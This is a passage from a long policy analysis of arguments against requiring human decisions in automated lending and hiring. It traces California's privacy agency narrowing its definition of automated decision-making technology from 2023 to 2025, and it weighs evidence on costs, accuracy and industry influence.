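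She also argues that senators repeated claims they had heard but left out the qualifications. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said that AI might one day help to cure cancer but that current systems could not. At the next hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses".

Leach's method shows well which ideas circulated, but it shows less well where the senators got them, because she presents representative quotations and does not compare the senators' views before and after the hearings. In one of her examples, Senator Cory Booker used the genie metaphor at the first hearing and Dally used it at the third, which is the reverse of the order we would expect if industry had influenced the senators.

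The hearings were also about AI in general, and the claim that AI is inevitable is a poor argument against a human-decision requirement. A legislature can forbid a bank to refuse Maria based on a score alone, even if scoring software is available everywhere.

### Technology as an argument

Companies can also use their products to support their case. In *Anti-Regulatory AI*, Yew and Judge (2025) describe six kinds of technology and practice that companies present as protective, and compare how companies publicly justify each one with how it could be used against regulation. Their framework comes from the legal scholar Tim Wu, who in 2003 distinguished between avoiding the burdens of existing law and changing future law.

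They classify encryption, decentralised training and synthetic data as avoidance. A company may claim, for example, that privacy law does not apply to encrypted records because they no longer identify anyone. Wu's idea of avoidance also includes switching to different conduct with the same effect. A bank would do this if it responded to a rule on solely automated decisions by having an employee sign every refusal its software produced.

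Opponents' arguments about technical change cover open-source releases, safety evaluations and alignment techniques, which aim to make AI systems behave as intended. Google asked the European Union in 2021 to keep open-source software outside its AI Act, and the final law included an exemption, though not for high-risk systems. The AI company Anthropic argued in 2024 that the immaturity of the science of evaluation was "a reason not to legislate too prescriptively, too early". CalChamber similarly said that the agency should wait for further research before requiring explanations, because researchers disagree about how far software can explain its decisions.

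Yew and Judge associate alignment techniques with a "human-out-of-the-loop" approach, which they say hides the human labour involved and makes it harder to determine who is liable. A company could use the same approach to argue that well-aligned software needs no human reviewer. Yew and Judge do not claim that the technologies fail to protect people. A catalogue of examples also cannot show what companies intended or whether they changed lawmakers' minds.

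### Hirschman's three categories

In *The Rhetoric of Reaction* (1991), the economist Albert Hirschman studied two centuries of opposition to civil rights, universal suffrage and the welfare state. He found that opponents repeatedly made three claims. The *perversity* claim is that a reform worsens the problem it is supposed to solve. The *futility* claim is that it changes nothing, and the *jeopardy* claim is that it endangers something valuable that society already has.

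CalChamber made several claims of perversity. It argued that if people withdrew their data from training, the data would be less representative of the population and the software less fair and accurate. It also argued that compulsory audits would take staff away from security and leave companies more open to attack. The claim that human reviewers make decisions worse is also a claim of perversity, and it challenges the human-authority norm more directly. The argument from inevitability is a claim of futility, while the arguments from innovation and competitiveness are claims of jeopardy because they present an existing lead as something regulation could destroy.

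Hirschman noticed that arguments from perversity and futility are hard to combine, because a reform that changes nothing cannot also do great damage. Leach found a similar tension between futility and jeopardy in the Senate, where industry witnesses described AI as unstoppable but also as fragile enough for regulation to hold it back. Opponents can avoid this tension by appealing to competitiveness, arguing that somebody will certainly build AI and that regulation only determines which country does.

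Hirschman's scheme fits the legal arguments badly because its categories all concern a reform's consequences. The claim that an agency lacks authority does not depend on how well the reform would work, and the dispute over the word "automated" is about meaning. Objections to expense also fit poorly, because a rule may cost more than it is worth without threatening any earlier achievement. Sorting an argument into a category does not refute it, since some reforms do backfire.

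### Rejecting the norm or disputing its scope

A more useful test for the human-authority norm is to ask what rule would still be possible if lawmakers accepted the argument.

| Argument | Rule that would still be possible | Position on the norm |
|---|---|---|
| The agency lacks authority | The same rule, passed as a statute | None |
| Legislators should act first | Any rule the legislature passes | None |
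| The definition is too broad | A rule on decisions that software makes alone | Accepts a narrow version |
| Rules should match those elsewhere | The rule that other jurisdictions have | Accepts the prevailing version |
| Human review costs too much | Review where mistakes do serious harm | Disputes the scope |
| Human review worsens decisions | Review only where people decide better | Rejects it for the other decisions |
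| Bound firms or countries lose | A rule that binds competitors too | Accepts it only on that condition |
| AI is inevitable | None, if taken literally | Rejects any limit as pointless |

CalChamber mostly disputed the scope of the rules. It was willing to accept an opt-out that preserved part of the norm, but its claim about decisions that a human can overturn would eliminate most of what the opt-out preserved.

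An argument against limits on AI development may even support limits on AI's authority to make decisions. Christina Montgomery, IBM's chief privacy and trust officer, asked the senators for "precision regulation". Leach quotes her as defining this as rules for "the deployment of AI in specific use cases", not for the technology itself. A law requiring a loan officer to decide every application would be such a rule. Montgomery did not endorse such a law, but an opponent who adopts her principle needs another reason to object to the law, such as its cost.

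## How well do these arguments hold up?

The efficiency argument combines a claim about accuracy with a claim about cost, and either could be true without the other. If loan officers make less accurate decisions than the bank's software, a law requiring officers to decide harms applicants even if the officers work for free.

### Do people improve the software's decisions?

Much of the evidence comes from older AI systems. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone pooled 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023 to compare people working alone, AI working alone and the two together. On average, the combination did worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The effect size was −0.23 (95 per cent confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), which is a loss of 2.3 points on a test whose scores have a standard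 deviation of ten points.

For lawmakers, the average matters less than how the results varied. Adding the AI improved results when people were better than the AI at a task, but adding a person made results worse when the AI was better. The losses came in decision-making tasks, while combinations did better at creating content. Combinations also outperformed people working alone.

Opponents of mandatory review can fairly cite these results when software outperforms the staff who would check it. But the comparison is a demanding test of combining software and staff, because a bank often does not know in advance which of the two is better at a given kind of decision.

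More recent experiments have used large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2025), in *GPT-4 Assistance for Improvement of Physician Performance on Patient Care Tasks*, asked 92 doctors how they would manage patients described in written cases. Doctors who could consult GPT-4, a model OpenAI released in 2023, scored 6.5 percentage points higher than doctors with only conventional resources, but took about two minutes longer per case. The doctors with GPT-4 scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, so the scoring did not show that they made the model's answers better or worse.

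Untrained users did much worse. In *Reliability of LLMs as Medical Assistants for the General Public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain medical scenarios and asked what might be wrong and what to do about it. The models alone identified a relevant condition about 95 per cent of the time. People who consulted the same models did so less than 35 per cent of the time, no better than a control group that used whatever sources it liked. The participants were playing patients seeking advice, so the result applies only loosely to loan officers, but it does show that a person with access to good software may still decide badly.

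In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Nikhil Agarwal, Alex Moehring and Alexander Wolitzky (2025) used an online fact-checking experiment to test ways of dividing work between people and AI. People gave the AI's predictions too little weight, mostly because they overrated their own judgement, and they made less effort when the AI was confident. The best arrangement let the AI decide alone when it was confident and sent uncertain cases to people, who could see its prediction. Nearly all the benefit came from automating the confident cases. This is good evidence against requiring a human to make every decision, at least for tasks like fact-checking, but the best arrangement still left the uncertain cases to people.

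An employer can also automate part of a process and leave the decision to people. In *Voice AI in Firms*, Brian Jabarian and Luca Henkel (2025) studied 70,000 applicants for customer-service jobs, some interviewed by an AI voice agent and some by a human recruiter. The AI interviews led to 12 per cent more job offers, and 17 per cent more of the applicants were still in the job after a month. Recruiters made every hiring decision, so the experiment cannot show what would have happened if software had made the final choice.

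Lending is harder to study than any of these tasks because if the bank refuses Maria, it never finds out whether she would have repaid. It can measure how many approved borrowers default, but it cannot directly count the good borrowers it turned away, who are the people a human review is supposed to help. A bank's claim that its software is more accurate than its officers therefore needs careful reading, because it may rest only on the applicants the bank accepted.

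### Green's case against human oversight

Ben Green, who studies governments' use of algorithms, is more critical of human reviewers. His paper *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) surveys 41 policies that call for people to oversee such systems and argues that people cannot do what these policies ask. They often defer to software when it is wrong, which is known as automation bias, and they also override it when it is right.

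Green's second point is that a safeguard that doesn't work can make things worse. He writes that oversight policies "legitimize government uses of faulty and controversial algorithms" (quoted in Kandikatla and Radeljić, *AI and Human Oversight*, 2025). An agency with dubious software can answer its critics by pointing to the official who signs off on each result, instead of fixing the software.

Opponents of weak review can use all of this. If Green is right, a law that makes a loan officer sign every refusal takes time and money and protects nobody. But he proposes *institutional oversight* rather than letting software decide alone. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm for the decision and produce evidence that any human oversight it plans will work. The public would then review that justification before the agency could adopt the system. This is a heavier burden than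 a signature, and a company that quotes Green against human review needs a reason for rejecting his proposal.

Whether a better rule can fix human review depends largely on why reviewers fail. An officer who has 72 seconds per file and no access to Maria's payslips would fail however good her judgement was, and a better rule could give her more time and the payslips. If she still defers to the score with an hour and the full file, more time will not help. The experiments suggest that both kinds of failure occur. A regulator could test for them by having a bank plant known errors in its officers' files. If the officers catch only five errors in a hundred, their review is nominal, regardless of the bank's written procedures.

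Green wrote about governments, and a private bank has no voters to approve its software. A regulator would have to take their place.

The California Privacy Protection Agency's *FSOR Appendix B*, a table of comments and replies, records that some commenters wanted California's rule to require that reviewers have sufficient time and resources as well as authority. The agency declined, replying that a duty to analyse the software's output already includes spending the time needed to do so. Its *Final Statement of Reasons* explains that if a business offers an appeal instead of an opt-out, the reviewer must know how to interpret the output, consider what the applicant submits and have the authority to change the decision. These conditions would rule out the worst kinds of nominal review, but Green would also want evidence that the reviewers catch mistakes.

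### What California's estimates counted

The agency had to estimate the cost of its rules before proposing them. In *Standardized Regulatory Impact Assessment*, Behnke, Chang and colleagues (2024) estimated that the whole draft would cost $3.5 billion in the first year and average about $1 billion a year over ten years. Cybersecurity audits, which have nothing to do with human decisions, made up $2 billion of the first-year figure. The rules on automated decisions would cost $835 million in the first year and $125 million to $250 million in each later year.

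The $835 million came from a short calculation:

1. A business would need four to six hours of work a day for sixty working days to comply.
2. At a software developer's rate of $91.14 an hour, that comes to between $21,874 and $32,810.
3. Either 25, 50 or 100 per cent of the 52,326 businesses under the privacy law would have to do this work.
4. The average across these possibilities is $835 million.

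The same assumptions allow any figure from about $290 million to $1.7 billion. Behnke and colleagues acknowledged that they based the hours on their own understanding of the rules, informed by what experts had told them about the other parts of the package.

A larger problem is that the calculation omits the cost of having a person make the decision. In a memo CalChamber commissioned, *Comments on August 2024 CPPA SRIA*, Genest and Williams (2024) listed costs that the assessment had left out, including the creation and running of "a non-automated process for each ADMT-covered decision" (ADMT is the agency's abbreviation for automated decision-making technology). If Maria opts out, her bank needs a loan officer as well as a web form, but the assessment priced only the form. This is their best criticism about human decisions. However, they did not estimate the missing cost, and they conceded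 that such effects are hard to quantify.

Their other objections concern the package as a whole. They complained that the hourly rates left out pensions, health insurance and similar costs, which add 30 per cent or more to wages. They also found what they called an arithmetical error in the benefits. The assessment divided the total growth in losses from cybercrime by the number of years, then compounded the result. If losses double in seven years, this method gives a growth rate of 14.3 per cent a year, but at that rate losses would multiply by about 2.5 over the period. The correct rate is 10.4 per cent. With this correction and a smaller one, Genest and Williams cut the forecast of California businesses' cybercrime losses in 2036 from $105.2 billion to $9.2 billion.

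If they are right, the mistake is serious, but it does not affect whether a person should decide on Maria's loan. Behnke and colleagues put a dollar value only on the reduction in cybercrime, because they found the benefits of the automated-decision rules too hard to quantify. The two sides were therefore arguing over a total that left out both the main cost and the main benefit of human decisions.

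The California Privacy Protection Agency's *Economic and Fiscal Impact Statement* puts the cost of the final package at $4.8 billion over ten years. Davis Wright Tremaine's *California Privacy Regulator Finalizes Automated Decisionmaking, Cybersecurity, and Risk Assessment Regulations* (2025), a law firm's summary, gives the earlier ten-year estimate as $9.725 billion and reports that the agency attributed the fall to the rules' narrower scope. The automated-decision rules shrank the most. The agency expected its 2025 redraft to cut their cost by 83 per cent, according to the National Law Review, which would leave about $142 million of the original $835 million. The cost fell because the rules now applied only where software replaced human decision-making or substantially did so, not because human decisions had become cheaper.

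The lower figure did not satisfy business groups. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Public Comment on CCPA Updates, Cyber, Risk, ADMT, and Insurance Regulations* cited a state estimate of $1.2 billion in direct costs and compared it with the $100 million a year at which federal law classes a rule as "major". That comparison shows that the rules are expensive, but not that their costs exceed their benefits. CalChamber called the agency's economic analysis "paper-thin" and said that even by this analysis, tens of thousands of Californians would lose their jobs. The agency did forecast 92,000 fewer jobs in 2028, but it also forecast 358,000 more in 2037. The economists' model had produced the same reversal for the draft because of savings from reduced cybercrime, so neither number is much evidence about the effect on loan officers.

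### The price of a review

The official figures leave out the reviewer, so an invented example is more useful. Suppose that a large lender receives one million applications a year and refuses 20 per cent of them, and that a reviewer costs $40 an hour.

| Cases a person reviews | Number | Time per case | Annual cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every application | 1,000,000 | 10 minutes | $6.7 million |
| Every refusal | 200,000 | 10 minutes | $1.3 million |
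| Appeals by 5% of those refused | 10,000 | 10 minutes | $67,000 |
| The same appeals | 10,000 | 6 hours | $2.4 million |

The six hours in the last row come from CalChamber's (2025) estimate of the cost of SB 7, a California bill on automated decisions at work. CalChamber assumed that 5 per cent of some 2.4 million workers eligible for bonuses would appeal each year and that each appeal would take a member of staff six to twelve hours. That comes to about 119,000 appeals and at least 715,000 hours of work. Both inputs are assumptions, and a dispute about a bonus may well take longer than one about a loan, but the table shows how much the total workload depends on them. At six hours each, 10,000 appeals take more staff time than a ten-minute check of all 200,000 refusals.

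The lender spends $6.67 to review each application, less than 0.05 per cent of a $15,000 loan. The example leaves out the cost of training and supervision, and the effects of delay. Maria can usually wait a day for a loan, but Kandikatla and Radeljić point out that delay can matter most in medical emergencies, where waiting for a second opinion may do harm.

Human review may also bring in money. If officers reverse 1 per cent of the 200,000 refusals, the lender makes 2,000 extra loans at a review cost of $667 each. A lender that earns more than that on a sound loan would gain from reviewing refusals even without a law. If the officers pick the wrong applicants, a few hundred defaults on loans of $15,000 could cancel the gain. The cost of human review therefore depends partly on its accuracy. If a lender knows that its officers choose badly, that is a better objection to review than the wages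 it pays them.

### Innovation after Europe's privacy law

Genest and Williams based their warning of annual losses in the tens of billions of dollars on a 2023 Goldman Sachs forecast that AI could raise world output by 7 per cent. For California, that would be $400 billion a year by 2036, so a rule that prevented even 5 per cent of the gain would cost $20 billion a year. But the forecast covers all uses of generative AI, and most of them don't involve decisions about anyone's job or loan.

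They also accused the agency's economists of ignoring innovation, which state law required them to consider. The assessment did have a section on innovation, but it was less than a page long. In its later impact statement, the agency assumed that regulation "can be expected to induce innovation by covered businesses".

Economists have better evidence from the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the European Union's privacy law, which took effect in May 2018. *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps* (Janssen, Kesler and colleagues, 2022) studied 4.1 million apps in Google's app store between 2016 and 2019. It found that the law led about a third of apps to leave and that the number of new apps fell by half. *Data, Privacy Laws and Firm Production* (Demirer, Jiménez Hernández and colleagues, 2024) used records from a large cloud-computing provider to compare European firms with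 similar American ones. The European firms cut their stored data by 26 per cent and their data processing by 15 per cent.

*Privacy Regulation and Firm Performance*, by Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente (2024), examined company accounts and found that firms exposed to the regulation lost about 8 per cent of their profits and 2 per cent of their sales, while large technology companies were mostly unaffected.

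Opponents can fairly cite this evidence that a broad privacy law can impose real costs and discourage some new products, although one of the law's aims was to reduce the amount of personal data stored.

None of these studies isolates the effect of requiring human decisions. The GDPR's limits on solely automated decisions took effect on the same day as its rules on consent, deletion and fines, so a fall in the number of apps could come from any of them. Europe's previous data-protection law also restricted automated decisions, so the GDPR's limits on them are an unlikely cause of a sudden change in 2018. Most apps do not make decisions like loan approvals, so a human-decision requirement would not affect them. A small developer may instead abandon an app because it cannot afford to rework how the app handles data. To measure the effect of a human-decision requirement, researchers would need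 a place that introduced one without other new rules, or firms that differed only in whether the requirement applied to them.

### Costs that every competitor pays

The competitiveness argument depends on whether competitors face the same cost. If Maria's bank alone chooses to review every application, it pays $6.67 per application that its rivals do not, so it has to charge more or earn less, and some borrowers will leave. If a law requires every bank to do the same, they all face the extra cost and can pass much of it on to borrowers without losing them to each other. No bank falls behind by complying, although borrowers pay a little more and some small loans may stop being worthwhile.

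Some managers who would prefer to keep their loan officers may be dismissing them only because rivals have done so. Competition gives these managers a reason to want a common rule that covers as many rivals as possible. A bank could therefore refuse to adopt human review on its own but sincerely support a law that required it of everyone.

The same rule can still burden some firms more than others. The California Privacy Protection Agency expected a typical business to spend $20,431 a year complying with the whole package and a small business to spend $16,377. A small firm would pay 80 per cent as much as a typical one, with far less revenue to cover it. *Privacy and Market Concentration* (Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg, 2023) found a similar pattern in Europe. Websites used 15 per cent fewer outside technology vendors shortly after the GDPR took effect, and the market for those vendors became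 17 per cent more concentrated because websites were more likely to drop the smaller ones.

Human review may be fairer to small firms than audits and paperwork, because its cost rises with the number of decisions. A credit union that spent ten minutes reviewing each of 1,000 applications a year would pay $6,667. It would pay nothing extra if its loan officers already read every file.

Opponents reply that no government can bind every competitor, and that foreign firms will take the business. The agency accepted that its rules might divert some customers to companies outside the state, though it expected the losses to be small. Genest and Williams argued instead that out-of-state companies selling to Californians would pay the full cost of compliance for a small part of their market, and might leave. The two complaints are hard to reconcile, because if outside companies must comply or leave,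 Californian businesses are not at a disadvantage in California, although their customers may have fewer choices and higher prices.

The reply is stronger for rules about workers than for rules about customers, because customer rules also bind foreign lenders if the state can enforce them. A foreign manufacturer that employs no Californians can let software hire and dismiss its staff, then sell its goods in California in competition with a local firm that must involve people in those decisions. Any labour standard creates the same problem. The size of the problem depends on how much of a firm's costs go to making decisions about staff, which for most manufacturers is probably very little compared with wages.

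### Reasons that do not depend on accuracy

Even if software made fewer mistakes than loan officers in every kind of case, people might still want a human to decide, so that they could challenge the decision and have it changed (*contestability*) and so that somebody would have to answer for it (*responsibility*).

Suppose Maria's score of 610 includes a default by another woman with the same name. The software may be more accurate than any loan officer across a million applicants and still be wrong about her. She needs to know why the bank refused her, to submit evidence and to reach someone who can act on it. *The Right to Contest AI* (2021), by Margot Kaminski and Jennifer Urban, defends a right of this kind. Urban chaired the California agency when it finished its rules.

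It is less obvious that contesting a decision requires a human. The bank could correct Maria's record and run the software again. A person is more useful when Maria gives a reason the software's designers did not foresee, such as a six-month drop in income while she cared for her dying father. A loan officer can ask whether that should count against her. Newer software can read a letter too, and may come to weigh such reasons well. If it does, the case for a human would rest on the belief that people are owed an answer from another person, which accuracy tests cannot settle.

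Applicants do not always prefer a human interviewer. When Jabarian and Henkel let job-seekers choose their interviewer, 78 per cent chose the AI. But those job-seekers knew only who would interview them, and human recruiters still made the hiring decisions, so their choice does not show that they would let software make the final decision.

Nominal human involvement can weaken responsibility. Kandikatla and Radeljić cite a warning that putting people into an automated process can create a "moral crumple zone", in which they take the blame for failures they had little power to prevent, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. If a bank officer approves 400 refusals a day and one is unlawful, her signature is on the letter, although her managers chose the cut-off and the pace of work. Her approval makes her responsible only if she can really decide, and the bank still has to answer for the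 system it gave her.

Protecting either value does harm if people decide less accurately than AI. If mandatory review led to 5,000 more wrongful refusals among a million applications, those applicants would be harmed to secure everyone else's right to a human decision. Appeals reduce this harm, because a person changes only decisions that somebody has challenged. The case for making a human decide from the start is therefore strongest where a mistake is serious or hard to reverse and the people affected are unlikely to challenge it.

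## How did California's rule change, and did industry cause it?

The California Privacy Protection Agency (CPPA) released its first draft definition of automated decision-making technology in November 2023, narrowed it twice, and approved the final version in July 2025. The first draft covered software that merely helped a person decide, while the final rule covers only software that replaces or nearly replaces human decision-making. Industry had asked for a narrower rule, but so had others, and the agency first narrowed the definition before it had opened any draft to formal comment.

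Suppose Maria is one of 300 applicants for a job. Software scores each application from 0 to 100 and ranks them. A hiring manager approves the ranking and interviews the top twelve. Maria ranked 140th, so she is rejected. Whether the rule covers her rejection depends on the draft and, in some drafts, on what the manager did before approving the ranking.

### The definition from 2023 to 2025

The CPPA's *Draft Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2023) covered any software that used personal information to make a decision, carry one out or "facilitate human decisionmaking", even if it was only "part of a system". Maria's employer would have been covered even if the manager had only glanced at the ranking, because a ranking can facilitate a decision without settling it.

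The employer would have had to tell Maria about the software beforehand and let her opt out, unless an exception applied. Three exceptions, for security, fraud prevention and physical safety, had little to do with ordinary hiring. A fourth covered software that a business needed to provide what the person had asked for, but only if the business had no reasonable alternative. The draft presumed that an alternative existed if others in the industry used one.

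A business could rebut this presumption by showing that the alternative was futile, less fair or extremely burdensome. The agency gave the example of a service that must screen thousands of CVs within a few hours for a same-day job. An employer with three weeks to fill one post would have found this much harder to argue, so Maria could probably have opted out.

Three months later, the CPPA's *Draft Risk Assessment and Automated Decisionmaking Technology Regulations* (2024) changed "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate". The rule now applied only if the software's output was "a key factor" in the person's decision. It would still have covered Maria's employer if the manager followed the ranking, but not if the manager read all 300 applications and used the ranking only to break ties.

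The March draft also rewrote the exceptions, which mattered more to Maria than the new definition did. An employer no longer had to show that it lacked an alternative. It could refuse an opt-out if it let applicants appeal to a qualified person with authority to overturn the decision. It could also refuse if it used the software solely to assess people's ability to do the job, had checked that the software worked and did not discriminate, and had adopted safeguards to ensure both remained true. An employer that met either set of conditions could have ranked Maria by software even if she asked to opt out, though it still owed her a notice and an explanation.

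The California Privacy Protection Agency kept the March definition when it opened the formal rulemaking on 22 November 2024. It made the large change in May 2025. According to a law firm's summary, Wilson Sonsini's *Key Changes to Upcoming AI, Risk Assessment, and Cybersecurity Regulations* (2025), the new draft applied only to technology that uses computation to "replace or substantially replace" human decision-making.

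The final rule has the same core definition. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2025) quotes it as saying that a business substantially replaces human decision-making when it uses the output "to make a decision without human involvement". A person's participation counts as human involvement only if the reviewer meets three conditions. She must:

1. know how to interpret the technology's output and use it to make the decision;
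2. "review and analyze the output of the technology", along with any other information relevant to making or changing the decision;
3. have the authority to make or change the decision based on that analysis.

The table applies each version to the manager who approved Maria's ranking.

| Version | Operative words | Does it cover a manager who approves the ranking unread? | Who studies it and the applications, but relies mainly on the ranking? | Who studies both and gives the ranking little weight? |
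|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | "facilitate" | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| March and November 2024 | "substantially facilitate" | Yes | Yes | No |
| May 2025 and final | "replace or substantially replace" | Yes | No | No |

California's Office of Administrative Law, which checks state regulations before they take effect, approved the package in September 2025. According to DLA Piper's *CCPA 2025 updated regulations* (2025), businesses must meet the requirements on automated decisions from 1 January 2027. Until then, the agency cannot bring the enforcement cases that would show how strictly it interprets the three conditions.

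### Human involvement as an exemption

The final rule does not require Maria's employer to involve a person in hiring. If software makes the decision, the employer must assess the risks, notify applicants, explain the software's role on request and offer an opt-out unless an exception applies. If a person is sufficiently involved, these duties do not apply, although some kinds of workplace monitoring still require a risk assessment. The definition therefore exempts decisions with enough human involvement, and an employer can use this exemption without applying for it.

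Lawyers noticed this quickly. According to an article in the National Law Review, organisations could use such technology and "avoid the burdensome compliance activities" as long as humans were sufficiently involved.

A company can therefore consistently oppose a requirement to involve a person in decisions and welcome an exemption for decisions that involve one. The requirement would make it pay for a person in every decision, while the exemption lets it pay for one only where that costs less than complying with the rule, or where it would have used one anyway.

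Comments on the May 2025 draft show both attitudes. The California Privacy Protection Agency's table of replies includes one comment supporting the words "without human involvement" because they directed the rule at systems with no human in the loop. The agency also grouped together a dozen comments criticising the human-involvement requirement as too vague. These proposed asking whether the reviewer was equipped to analyse outputs "when appropriate", instead of "mandating review of each individual result". Maria's employer could then have argued for the exemption even if the manager had never looked at her score. The agency rejected the change.

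The commenters had a financial reason to ask. If the manager's time costs $40 an hour, spending ten minutes on each of the 288 applicants she does not interview would take 48 hours and cost $1,920. Approving the whole ranking in two minutes would cost $1.33. An employer that could qualify for the exemption either way would have little reason to pay for the longer review.

The exemption could still help some applicants, because an employer whose software now rejects people on its own might assign a recruiter to read their files. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, argue that law regularly affects whether organisations keep humans in such systems or remove them. They also warn that policymakers can fall into a "MABA-MABA trap" by adding a human to make up for an algorithm's weaknesses. The name comes from old lists of what "men are better at" and "machines are better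 at".

California's agency avoided the crudest form of this trap by setting conditions for the reviewer, but it assumed that notice is unnecessary when a reviewer meets them. Under the 2024 drafts, an employer that relied on the ranking would have had to tell Maria so, even if a careful manager made the final choice. Under the final rule, the employer doesn't have to tell her if a careful manager is involved, so she may never learn about the software.

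### How much nominal review does the definition exclude?

The final definition requires reviewers to have the authority to change the decision and to analyse whatever information is relevant to it. It does not mention whether they have enough time, which the agency considers part of the duty to analyse. A manager who signs off on a ranking without reading it does not qualify, even if they could overturn it. The agency therefore rejected CalChamber's argument that a decision is not automated if a human can overturn it.

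Another provision supports this reading. *7220(c)(5)(B)*, as reproduced on the compliance website myctrl.tools, requires a business to tell people, before it uses the technology, the role of any human who takes part "in a manner that does not meet the requirements" for human involvement. That clause would be unnecessary if any participation met those requirements. *7222(b)(3)*, on the same website, contains a similar clause about what a business must explain after a decision.

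Maria's case is harder if the manager carefully reads the twelve top-ranked applications and ignores the other 288, including hers. The manager is involved in choosing among the twelve, but nobody has considered Maria. Her employer might argue that the manager reviewed the ranking as a whole. Maria could reply that the information relevant to her rejection included her own application. The agency's answer on a related point favours her. When it was asked to exempt the search-term software that recruiters use to narrow a pool of applicants, it said that the rule would apply if such software made a significant decision without human involvement. But it also said that reviewers need not analyse "all" information, which the employer could cite.

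The words "replace human decisionmaking" might also help Maria. The rule defines "substantially replace" but not "replace", according to JD Supra's *New CCPA Risk Assessment and Automated Decision-making Technology Regulations*. She could argue that software that screens out 288 people has replaced human decision-making for them, even if a manager decided about the rest.

A conscientious reviewer can also satisfy all three conditions and never change a decision. Suppose the manager spends ten minutes on each application and agrees with the software 300 times. The software may have been right every time, or she may have deferred to it out of automation bias. Some commenters raised this problem and asked for reasonable limits on how many cases a reviewer handles. The agency replied that its definition already set a "clear performance-based standard". But the definition specifies what the reviewer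 must know, do and have authority to do, without setting any measure of how well she performs, such as the share of planted errors she catches.

The larger weakness is that the employer is the first to decide whether the rule covers it. Swati Chintala of TechEquity, a group that campaigns on technology and work, warned the board that an employer could "self-certify itself out of coverage", according to Privacy Daily's *Calif Privacy Agency Provides More Time to Digest Revised ADMT Draft* (2025). The agency answered that a business could not do this because a false claim would break the law. That is correct, but someone still has to discover the false claim. An employer that thinks it is exempt sends no notice, so its applicants have little reason to complain.

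This can happen without employers lying. In *Meaningful human involvement*, the ICO, Britain's data-protection regulator, found that most employers it examined believed their recruitment tools only supported human decisions, when the evidence showed they were using the tools to make solely automated ones. British law differs from California's, but in both places an employer has to decide whether its own staff are meaningfully involved. On paper, California's definition excludes most nominal review, but its effect will depend on how often the agency inspects what reviewers actually do.

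### What would count as evidence of influence?

A rule can change in the way an industry wants without the industry having caused the change. Four kinds of evidence can help determine whether it did, but each can mislead.

Timing can rule out a letter as the cause of any change that came before it. A later change may still have another cause, especially when officials hear from many people in the same month.

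Matching language is stronger evidence of industry influence when the wording is unusual. If an agency's rule repeats an odd phrase from a trade association's letter, coincidence is unlikely, but the match is much weaker evidence if the phrase already appears in several privacy laws.

An agency's stated reasons matter because the agency knows why it acted, but it also writes them expecting opponents to sue. It may present a concession as its own expert judgement, or thank commenters for a change it had already decided to make.

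The hardest step is to consider other possible causes and ask whether the rule would have changed without the industry. Some of these causes are not independent of the industry. If trade associations persuaded a governor, who then persuaded the agency, the industry still influenced the rule indirectly.

### Timing and wording

CalChamber's letter of February 2025 cannot explain the change from "facilitate" to "substantially facilitate", because the agency made that change eleven months earlier. But industry had other opportunities to make its case. The agency invited preliminary comments in February and March 2023, according to the timeline in the CPPA's *CCPA Updates, Cybersecurity Audits, Risk Assessments, Automated Decisionmaking Technology, and Insurance Regulations*. Three days after the first draft appeared, the law firm Willkie told clients in *CPPA Draft Regulations on Automated Decisonmaking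 Technology and AI* (2023) that the draft's key terms went beyond "existing law anywhere in the world".

The board's own discussion is an equally good explanation for the change. According to a law-firm account on JD Supra, the meeting of 8 December 2023 showed how hard it was to balance privacy against the burden on business. Members who saw this would have had reason to narrow the draft even if no company had written to them.

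The timing fits industry influence much better in 2025. The formal comment period closed on 19 February. In late March, the staff published possible major revisions alongside smaller ones, as reported in Privacy Daily's *Calif. Privacy Board Weighs Automated Decision Rules Next Week* (2025). To the law firm Perkins Coie, the agency had seemed ready to press on with far-reaching rules. But the board spent much of its 4 April meeting discussing how to pare them back, as the firm's *CPPA Signals Significant Revisions Ahead* recounts.

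According to Wilson Sonsini's *CPPA Board Grapples with Public Concerns* (2025), the staff offered the board three alternatives to the definition, one of which would have broadened it to cover technology that merely assisted a decision with a material impact. Privacy World's *The Future for California's Latest Generation of Privacy Regulations Is Uncertain* (2025) reports that the board instead told the staff to narrow the scope, add examples and look for ways to cut businesses' costs. The staff presented the new definition on 1 May, ten weeks after the comment period closed.

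The rule's wording is weaker evidence of industry influence. CalChamber had asked for a definition limited to "solely automated technology" with the "primary purpose" of making a significant decision, and the agency adopted neither phrase. The final rule's phrase "without human involvement" appears in CalChamber's letter, but there CalChamber was describing a standard it attributed to privacy laws elsewhere. The three conditions for a reviewer more closely resemble the test of Alastair Mactaggart, the board member who wanted no opt-out where a human was "materially involved". CalChamber had quoted him, so this resemblance does not establish who persuaded whom.

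The best match concerns a smaller point. The May draft said that automated decision-making technology "includes profiling", which means using software to evaluate or predict things about a person, such as performance at work. Commenters feared that the rule would therefore cover software that analysed people without making decisions about them. One proposal was to include only profiling that "replaces or substantially replaces human decisionmaking". The agency replied that the rule was already clear, then added almost exactly those words. The commenters very probably caused this change, but if the agency's reading of the May draft was right, it made the rule more certain without narrowing it.

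### The agency's reasons and the rival causes

The law firm Alston & Bird attributes the May revisions to both the formal comments and the board's instructions in April. In its later replies, the agency openly acknowledged that it had considered the burden on businesses, saying that the revised definition addressed "a higher-risk use" of the technology and would "further simplify implementation for businesses at this time".

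The agency adopted much of what CalChamber wanted but never accepted its main legal argument. It insisted that the statute did not limit it to regulating solely automated decisions, and that it had authority for both the original and revised definitions. It may have revised the definition to avoid a lawsuit, reduce costs or calm its political critics, and its replies are consistent with all three motives.

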